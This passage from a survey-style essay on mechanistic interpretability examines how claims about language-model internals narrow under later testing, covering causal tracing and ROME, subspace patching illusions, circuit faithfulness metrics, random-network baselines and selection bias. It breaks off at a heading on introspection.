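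Yuan and Søgaard (2025) have since extended the finding to more models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, recovered the board layout from all seven with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier work provided. It is stronger evidence that the board representation is common, but high accuracy and similar features don't show that the other models use the representation as Othello-GPT does.

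### Tracing a fact through a model

Research on how language models recall facts shows the other kind of narrowing, in which the causal effect is real but the explanation is too strong. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the place where a model retrieves a fact. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, set out the three runs it requires:

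1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher records the activations at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about and usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean activation at one token and layer and lets the rest of the model continue. Restoring a single layer's contribution has little effect, so researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.

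The researcher repeats the third run for each token and layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the result as the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In their example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring some MLP layers at the last token of "Needle" raised that probability to 0.6, the tracing effect there would be (0.6 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 65%.

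Averaged over many facts, the effect is large in two places. One is the end of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other is the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, where MLPs contribute most. Meng and colleagues interpreted the second site as the place where the model retrieves the fact, and designed an editing method, ROME, around it.

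ROME treats an MLP layer's output weights W as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key k is the layer's internal activation at the last token of the subject, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To change a fact, the method finds a new value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and then makes the smallest suitable change to the weights:

$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}, \qquad a = v^* - Wk, \qquad b^{\top}k = 1$$

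For the key k, the new weights give the intended value, W′k = Wk + a = v*. The method chooses b to affect other keys as little as possible. In GPT-J, the average edit at the default layer, layer 6, achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

Tracing had located the fact, and changing the weights at that location had changed it, so the two results together seemed to show that those weights store the fact.

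### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase and colleagues noticed that the argument relied on averages. The average tracing effect was largest in roughly the layers where edits worked best on average, but individual facts varied widely. Tracing located many of them in layers 1–3 or 16–20 of GPT-J, well outside the range that editing methods normally target. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, editing layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing locates near layer 6 than for others.

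They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, then used ROME at each of those layers to insert a false answer, such as putting the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

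At layer 6 the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from its failure at that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But the high scores at the other layers are also evidence against the original argument. If an edit had to replace a fact in the layer that stores it, ROME should have failed often at layers where tracing found almost nothing.

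Hase and colleagues also tried editing methods whose results depended less strongly on the layer, including fine-tuning one layer or five with a limit on how far any single weight could change. They also tried edits with different goals, including erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and restoring the answer the model had given in the corrupted run. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations.

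Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing is useful because it shows where the activations carry information about a fact as the model processes a prompt, and it helped reveal the role of early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. But the best place to edit is a separate question, and a successful edit in one place is not evidence that the fact was stored there. They summarize their explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong enough edit to one layer can override what the others contribute.

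More recent work supports the pattern in the averages. Park and Jo traced facts in Llama 3, Qwen2.5, and two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks across a whole text instead of writing from left to right. The same early site appeared in all four models, though it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. The best layers for editing overlapped with this site but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

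The claim that an MLP layer stores a given fact has narrowed to a claim about averages. Restoring early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token usually brings back part of the answer, and editing there usually works, but tracing an individual fact is almost no help in choosing where to edit it. The averaged claim now also extends to a type of model that barely existed when Meng and colleagues proposed it.

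### How a patch can create its own pathway

Hase and colleagues left open how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, offer an answer, which came out of a problem with a more precise kind of patching. Instead of copying a component's whole activation, researchers often copy only its value along one direction, in the hope of isolating a single feature. If v is that direction, with length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

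$$h' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $h_B$ is the component's activation on B, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the lengths of the two activations along v.

A simplified version of their toy network shows what can go wrong. A component has two units with activations $(h_1, h_2)$, and the model's output is

$$y = s + 2h_2$$

where s is a signal that bypasses the component entirely. On input A, s is 1 and the component's activation is (1, 0). On input B, s is −1 and the activation is (−1, 0). The first unit therefore tracks the input, but nothing depends on it. Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The output is 1 on A and −1 on B, and the component contributes nothing to either.

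Now take the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The lengths along it are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to B's activation:

| Copied from A into B | Activation on B after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| First unit | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Second unit | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

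Only the last patch changes the output, and it produces exactly the output for A. It uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, producing an activation, (0, 1), that neither input causes. The causal effect is real, but it comes from a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A researcher who tried only this patch would wrongly conclude that the component carries the signal.

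Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers in layers 9 to 11 a signal about which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. They ran it in two places: inside the MLP layer between the two groups of heads, and in the residual stream that connects them. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 0% means no effect, and 100% means that the average preference has disappeared:

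| What they patched | Inside the MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP results resemble the toy example. The direction in the MLP layer has a substantial effect, but the effect mostly disappears when the direction's disconnected part is removed. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, so Makelov and colleagues treat it as a success for DAS. They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and still found a direction with a strong effect, even though a random layer has learned nothing about names.

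They then tested 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of two landmarks, and found directions inside MLP layers where patching made the model give the second answer instead of the first. Again the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing. They proved that for every such patch, a ROME-style change to the weights gives the same output at the patched token, and found that the two interventions had nearly the same effect on the model's answers. This explains how ROME can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. Information about the subject passes through the layer's internal activations anyway, and the edit connects it to the output.

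Makelov and colleagues expect such pathways to be common. Whenever one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, the MLP layers between them also receive it, even if they don't use it. These layers are several times wider inside than the stream, so they have many disconnected directions that vary with the signal, and others that could affect the output but normally don't. A search that optimizes only for the final effect can combine the two. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch, and using other methods to check what a direction does.

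### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the phenomenon reflects how networks distribute information over many units, and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. Several of them had developed DAS, and Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the paper they were answering.

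Their example uses the same kind of toy network, with the bypassing signal as a third unit. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. But it splits into two parts:

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

The first part has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Suppose the researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Patching along the whole direction gives an output of 5, but patching along the second part alone gives only 1.8. The correct direction has lost 80% of its effect, so the test would label it an illusion.

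This depends on the length of the second part. Wu and colleagues leave that length unchanged, but they note that the original code rescales such vectors to length 1, and they expect this to make the loss larger. In the calculation, rescaling has the opposite effect, since the patch then produces 5 and the direction passes. The test still doesn't work in this network, because the illusory diagonal direction also produces 5 after rescaling. Only one direction affects the output of such a small network, so every candidate has the same connected part, and the example can't show whether the test works in a real model.

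Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction reversed the model's choice of name on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the other measure can show a large effect even when the model's answer stays the same. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% on this measure. They also criticise the experiment on facts for training each direction on a single pair. Such a direction may only force one particular answer and would probably fail on any other fact.

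The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than about the label. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position, they got nearly the same figures: patching reversed about 70% of choices in the residual stream and 4% inside the MLP layer. Both groups therefore think this layer carries little of the signal. Makelov and colleagues also say the effect is strongest when a search overfits a small dataset, which agrees with the criticism of single pairs. Removing the disconnected part may be an unreliable test alone, but the comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss. If patching a direction changes the answer but patching the entire activation that contains it doesn't, the patch is probably doing something the model doesn't do.

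### An audit of 186 claims

These cases raise the question of how often published claims are stronger than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues made a first attempt to measure this in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They placed each claim on the causal ladder twice, once for the method and once for the wording:

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
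| Association | Probes, attention patterns, inputs that activate a feature | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering, causal tracing | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "stores", "the circuit" |

The gap is the difference between the two rungs. A probing result reported as "the model encodes X" has a gap of two, and a patching result reported as "the circuit" has a gap of one. The researchers excluded one claim because it rested on conceptual analysis. Of the other 185, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. So 53.5% (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) had wording that readers could take as stronger than the method supports. The share was almost the same in abstracts as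 elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

The result depends heavily on how one reads a few common verbs. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the property, which is a bottom-rung claim. The audit's codebook puts the word on the top rung, but the checklist for authors at the end of the paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The codebook also puts "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording, the overall share fell to 47%, so they describe 47% to 54% as the robust range.

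That range looks too narrow given how the claims were classified. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, classified them first with human oversight, and then seven models, including Opus 4.5, classified them all again using identical instructions. The seven models found gaps in 34% to 66% of the claims. Opus 4.5 found them in 42%, well below its original figure. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.66 on the rung of the method and 0.56 on the rung of the claim. The second figure is below the 0.6 threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Agreement on how confident each model was in its answers was only 0.11, so the finding that confidence fell as gaps grew may reflect only the first annotator's habits. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly because the claim's location in the paper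 was wrong.

The audit measures whether a paper's claims go beyond what its methods can support. Such claims can still be true, so even an exact figure of 53.5% would not mean that half of the claims are false. If Li and colleagues had stopped after their probes and written that Othello-GPT "encodes" the board, the audit would have recorded the largest possible gap. The later edits would then have shown that the model does use the board, but the score would have stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example from their sample, a paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. It received a gap, although several groups had replicated its findings. Conversely, a carefully worded claim about a correlation has no gap even if the correlation later disappears.

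A gap shows which experiment still has to be done. For a probing result, the missing experiment is an intervention on the direction the probe found, and for a patching result it is often a search for other components that could produce the same effect. Finding out how many of the 99 claims with a gap are false would require running those experiments.

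## How the choice of test makes a first result look stronger

Even those experiments would not settle every case, because the result of an intervention depends on how the researcher carries it out. A researcher testing a circuit has to choose what to put in place of the ablated parts, how to score the output, and what to compare the score with. Reasonable choices can give very different results, as the two measures of in-context learning did. Choices that give impressive results are more likely to end up in a paper.

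### What replaces the ablated parts

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much the faithfulness of the IOI circuit depends on the details of the ablation. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. They had averaged the right name's lead over the wrong one across all prompts, for the circuit and for the full model, and then divided the first average by the second. For the ablation, they had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues varied this and several other choices:

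| Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole heads | Ablate individual connections | Higher |
| Use an average as the replacement | Use the value from one other prompt | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Treat each position in the sentence separately | Treat all positions alike | Lower |
| Average over about seven prompts per template | Average over more prompts | Higher |
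| Average the leads, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Others scored below 0%, meaning the circuit favours the wrong name. The first row is the most awkward for the original claim, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, and the test that best fits this description gave a median well above 100%. The direction of the change also isn't general, since keeping whole components is what inflated accuracy in the Pythia copying circuits.

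The choice in the last row, whether to average before or after dividing, can change the score a lot. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. The average leads are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit's faithfulness is 89%. Dividing first gives 75% for one prompt and 200% for the other, which average to 138%. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name can dominate the second calculation, because it divides by a number close to zero. A few of the IOI prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, so the circuit matches the model well on average but not on many individual prompts.

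Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers to examine whether one kind of ablation is the right one. Other researchers had compiled these models from programs, so the algorithm was known in advance. One model computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with zero (zero ablation) destroys the information and breaks the computation, but replacing it with the signal from another input (resampling) changes nothing. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

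In an earlier comparison, three automated search methods had failed to recover the full circuits of two such models. The methods used resampling, or an approximation to it, while the reference circuits assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods recovered the reference circuits perfectly.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names. Zero ablation also tests how the model determines that a name should come next. Neither test is wrong, but "87% faithful" is incomplete without the method, and comparing percentages across papers is risky. The seven earlier studies they reviewed used seven different combinations of methodological choices.

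### Higher scores for worse circuits

A score that shifts with the method could still be useful if it put circuits in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, F, by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts they measured its behaviour, Q, which for most tasks is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. Q always uses resampling, whatever method F uses. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower, F misranks the pair when

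$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The first experiment used published circuits with some of their parts swapped for parts from outside. No search method was involved, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. On the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year, F misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% with zeros, which is about the rate expected by chance. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on Q.

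Part of this increase is built into the comparison, because Q uses resampling. If zero ablation gives the circuit a different task than resampling does, as it did in the compiled models, the two scores can disagree without either being wrong. Still, a circuit chosen for its score under zero ablation may do badly under resampling. Zeros aren't always the worse choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with their altered versions of it, F misranked 33.9% of pairs when ablation used averages and 3.9% when it used zeros.

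They then compared circuits that automated methods had found. Across four tasks in pretrained language models, with resampling for both F and Q, the share of misranked pairs ranged from 13.2% to 24.4% depending on the search method. Most of these errors were small, with a median loss in Q of 0.67 percentage points, or about two of 300 answers (100 prompts, each run with three different replacements). Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of five points or more. Sampling noise probably caused many of the other misrankings, so faithfulness under resampling seems a reasonable guide to large differences between circuits but a poor one to small differences.

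Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the fact that heads inside a circuit normally receive signals from components outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may then score well because the replacements disrupt it little, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well than a lower-scoring circuit.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that F misranked on both sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least half a point. They restored some of the full model's own signals on connections outside the circuits and checked whether F now ranked the better circuit higher. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They had sorted the connections into groups, and for 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed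 to the errors. It would be stronger if they had also measured how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking, because the search could try up to 50 sets of signals per pair.

### Ties and other settings

Comparisons between circuits also involve choices, some of which are easy to miss in the code. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training forced 75% of the weights to zero. For each model, they ranked the 1,024 attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections ran through each head, and took the top ten.

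The two lists overlapped a great deal. The number of heads on both lists, divided by the number on either, averaged 0.666 on prompts that both models solved, which corresponds to sharing eight heads out of ten, and 0.554 on prompts that they narrowly failed. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the code broke ties in the order it numbered the heads, so tied heads with early numbers tended to get onto both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028 and 0.027, or about half a head out of ten.

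Someone who saw only the first figures would probably have concluded that the two models share a circuit. The corrected figures show that this comparison gives almost no evidence of shared heads. The models could still share a circuit, since heads with different numbers can do the same job in different models.

Ties are one setting among many. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) fixed the analysis plan in advance, then searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, including the search objective, ablation, metric and size threshold. A fixed rule turned each of the 7,561 circuits that passed the threshold into a short statement about where the model does the task and how many components it uses. Two randomly chosen circuits had different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, which covered 41% of the circuits,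 placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next, which covered 28%, placed it mainly in late layers.

Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, statements about the layers alone differed 27% of the time, versus 38% for random circuits, so the searches are not just picking circuits at random. These statements are also crude, since the circuit that Wang and colleagues described needs heads at several depths. The random choice of prompts accounted for almost none of the variation, so a replication that reran a search with the same settings on new prompts would make the result look far more stable than it is.

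### Dead salmons and null baselines

A high score also means little without a null baseline. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed by chance.

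Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so "dreadful" and "delightful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn the difference from labelled examples.

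Other methods have similar failures, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoders often got similar interpretability scores on random and trained transformers, although the features from random transformers were mostly tied to one or a few tokens.

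As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose running the whole method again on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If T is the score on the trained network and T₁ to T_B are the scores on B random copies, they estimate the p-value as

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

The p-value estimates how often a random network would score at least as well as the trained one. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of random networks could justify.

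The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 20 random copies for each:

- For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None was distinguishable from the random copies, though the gap grew in later layers.
- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the last layers of a small Pythia model passed clearly.

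The test therefore removes some findings and keeps others, but with only 20 copies it is coarse. A trained network that beats all of them gets p = 1/21, or 0.048, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy matches it, p rises to 0.095 and the finding fails. The sentiment result shows that the probes gave no good evidence of anything learned, but BERT may still have learned something about sentiment.

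The choice of baseline also determines what a passing result means. In the test on places, the trained numbers for each token already contain some geography, so the random copies kept them and randomised only the layers above. The test therefore measured what the layers add. Sheng and Fu also measured overlap between groups of connections, and there the baseline decided whether the result was significant. The overlap was 0.163 on the solved prompts. Groups drawn with equal probability overlapped by 0.126 on average, so the observed figure looked significant (p = 0.04). When groups with higher scores were more likely to be drawn, as they are in a real ranking, the average rose to 0.155 and the observed figure was no longer significant (p = 0.32).

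Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". Correcting for multiple tests removed the false result in the salmon study, but in interpretability several incompatible explanations may fit all the data and beat every random network. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and report how many alternatives also fit the evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) similarly says, in discussing acceptance tests, that a result can pass a null control even if the scientific claim behind it is false.

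### The largest of 144 effects

The salmon's problem also distorts the size of an effect. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matters for some task. A researcher ablates each head in turn, and each measured effect is pure noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researcher then reports the head with the largest effect. On average, that effect will be

$$E[\max] = 144\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{143}\,dx \approx 2.6$$

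where φ is the density of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single measurement falls below x. One useless head chosen in advance would exceed 2 standard deviations only about 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 144 does so is 96%. Searching more components makes this worse. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections at the level of detail Mahale used, and the largest of that many noise measurements would average about 4.1.

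Now the researcher ablates the winning head again on new prompts. The head won because its noise happened to be large and positive the first time. The noise in the new measurement is independent of the first, so the expected effect is 0.

When some heads do matter, the largest effect shrinks only part of the way. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ. For a head with measured effect m, the expected true effect is

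$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,m$$

If the spread of true effects (τ) and the noise (σ) are both 1, the largest of 144 measured effects averages about 3.7, and a second measurement of the same head averages about 1.9. The head probably matters, but only half as much as it first seemed to. If the noise is only a fifth as large as the spread of true effects, the second measurement is on average just 4% smaller. Shrinkage is therefore a serious problem for small effects measured on few prompts, but a minor one for effects far larger than the noise, such as those of the name movers in IOI.

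To correct this, the researcher can pick the head on one set of prompts and report its effect on a held-out set. The held-out figure is unbiased for that head, as long as the researcher measures it once and doesn't go back to pick a different head if the result is weak. Yin and Steinhardt also use separate tasks to score and test attention heads. With 144 heads, a standard correction raises the significance threshold from 1.6 to about 3.4 standard deviations. This prevents most false discoveries, but it doesn't replace a held-out test, because any effect that barely passes the higher threshold is still likely to be an overestimate.

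Geng and colleagues' search for signals to restore shows how many apparent successes a held-out test can remove. For each of 100 cases, they tried ten sets of connection groups at each level of restoration. When they restored about 80% of the groups, they found a set that corrected the ranking in 92 cases, and all 92 held up on new prompts. When they restored about 5%, they found one in 72 cases, but only 60 held up, so some of the smaller sets had evidently succeeded by luck.

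Testing on new prompts corrects only for luck in the choice of the original ones. If zero ablation exaggerates a head's importance, it will do so again on held-out prompts from the same templates, and a tie-breaking rule that favours early heads will favour them again. To detect such errors, the researcher has to change the method as well as the data, for example by replacing the head's output with a value other than zero, chosen in advance.

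## What the pattern predicts for a new result

Once a claim has narrowed, it is easy to explain why. If the cases follow a pattern, a reader of a new paper should be able to predict which part of its claim will weaken and which will remain, and later results should be able to prove that prediction wrong.

### Warning signs

Each prediction below starts from a feature that a reader can find in the paper itself.

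| Feature of the new paper | What would probably survive | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It finds one circuit or head and doesn't search for others | The part is one of several that can do the task | Searches that penalise reuse keep returning the same parts |
| It gives a broad name, such as "reasoning", to one narrow measurement | The claim holds for the quantity measured, while other abilities with the same name depend on other parts | Other measures of the ability respond to the same ablations |
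| It tests one model, or short prompts from one template | The division of labour carries over, but the particular heads and the exact formula don't | The formula predicts the outputs of other models on longer and differently worded prompts |
| It relies on a probe, or on patching a direction optimised for its effect | The property is readable, or the direction can control the output | Patching the whole activation has the same effect, and removing the direction breaks the behaviour |
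| It reports the largest of many effects, using one kind of ablation | The effect is real but smaller | The effect keeps its size on new prompts and with a different replacement |

The IOI circuit, refusal and binding cases suggest what happens to a claim when nobody has looked for alternatives, and the induction heads case shows the risk of giving a result a broad name. Modular addition is the main guide to which parts of a claim will hold in a different network, and fact editing is the main guide to which parts will hold under a better causal test.

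These signs are not conclusive. The original Othello-GPT paper studied one small model trained on one game, yet its causal claim held up well in later tests. The record seems to predict how a claim will weaken better than whether it will. A paper with none of these signs can also be wrong, for example because of a bug in the ablation code that the abstract would not reveal.

### How many passing claims are true as stated

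Passing a test makes a claim more credible, but how much more depends on which other claims would also have passed. The following calculation illustrates this, and all its inputs are invented.

Suppose researchers make 1,000 strong claims of the form "H is the mechanism for T", of which 200 are true as stated and 800 are true only in a weaker form. A test passes 90% of the first group (180 claims) and 50% of the second (400 claims). So 580 claims pass, and 31% of those are true as stated. If the test passes only 10% of the second group, 260 claims pass and the share rises to 69%.

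The same result follows from multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio of the two pass rates:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.9}{0.5} = 0.45 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.25$$

Odds of 0.45 to 1 correspond to 31%, and odds of 2.25 to 1 to 69%. The starting share matters about as much as the test does:

| Strong claims true before the test | True among those that pass, lenient test (50%) | True among those that pass, strict test (10%) |
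|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 50% |
| 20% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 64% | 90% |

If the lenient test passed every true claim instead of 90% of them, the share of passing claims that are true would rise only from 31% to 33%. Halving the pass rate of the weaker claims, from 50% to 25%, would raise it to 47%. Repeating the lenient test doesn't help much, because a weaker claim that passed once will usually pass again for the same reason.

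Ablating a single head is a lenient test of whether it is "the mechanism", because accuracy often drops whether the head is the only one that does the job or one of four. A strict test would give a different result if only the weaker claim were true. Examples are a search for other heads that can do the same job, or prompts on which two rival explanations predict different answers. The 20% is a base rate, the share of strong claims in the literature that are true, before testing rules any out.

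Nobody has measured any of these numbers, because that requires a set of claims whose truth is already known. For language models, researchers know only which claims have survived so far. They could estimate the two pass rates on transformers compiled from programs, where they know the algorithm, by writing true and exaggerated claims about each model and counting how many of each pass. The rates might differ for trained models, and this method would not measure the base rate. The calculation also leaves out claims that are simply false, which would lower the share further if some of them passed.

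### Cases chosen because they shrank

The cases behind the warning signs were selected in ways that favor claims that narrowed. Some of them are well known because they narrowed, a confirmation of a famous result attracts less attention than a correction, and anyone who surveys narrowing looks for examples of it. Suppose that researchers retest 100 claims and 40 narrow. If a survey includes half of the claims that narrowed and a tenth of those that held, 20 of its 26 cases will have narrowed, which is 77% compared with 40% of all the claims retested.

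The same problem affects a much harsher verdict on the field. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, support it with five examples:

- feature visualisations, which are pictures of what makes a neuron respond
- saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that seem to matter for a decision
- a neuron in BERT whose apparent meaning vanished on a second dataset
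- the multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla
- sparse autoencoders

All five are disappointments, and the article doesn't explain how it chose them.

The selection of cases distorts the apparent rate of narrowing more than the forms it takes. For example, ROME can edit a fact in a layer where tracing finds almost nothing, and that is true regardless of how the case was chosen. But selection may also skew the mix of forms. Rerunning an old experiment on longer prompts takes much less compute than retraining a model to test a claim about its development, so narrowings of scope may look more common than they are.

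A fair sample of claims would be drawn at random, for example from all the interpretability papers at a few conferences in one year, before anyone looked up what became of them. The researchers would record how each claim is worded in the abstract and in the results section, and decide in advance what counts as narrowing. They would then test every claim with about the same effort, including the less interesting ones. Claims that nobody can retest, because the model is closed or the code is lost, would have to stay in the count as unresolved. If half of 100 retested claims had narrowed, the 95% confidence interval would be about 40% to 60%, which is coarse but far better than the existing evidence. Joshi and colleagues audited more than 100 claims, but they graded the wording and didn't rerun the experiments.

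Most of the results that held describe an operation specific enough to yield predictions about inputs very unlike the ones that suggested it, although the same caveat applies to this pattern. Induction heads copy random tokens, and edits to Othello-GPT's internal board representation work even on positions that no legal game can reach. The Othello edits also produced a particular predicted answer, which is less likely to happen by accident than making the output worse.

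The claim about head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, has even broadened. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing later found that the head does something similar on ordinary text, where it suppresses words that the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the passage. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue between researchers, reports that the head keeps 77% of its effect on the model's loss when it is restricted to copy suppression, but only 30% to 40% when it is restricted to a more specific account of what determines where it attends. As with modular addition, the general description has held up better than the detailed one.

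### A test case: introspection in language models

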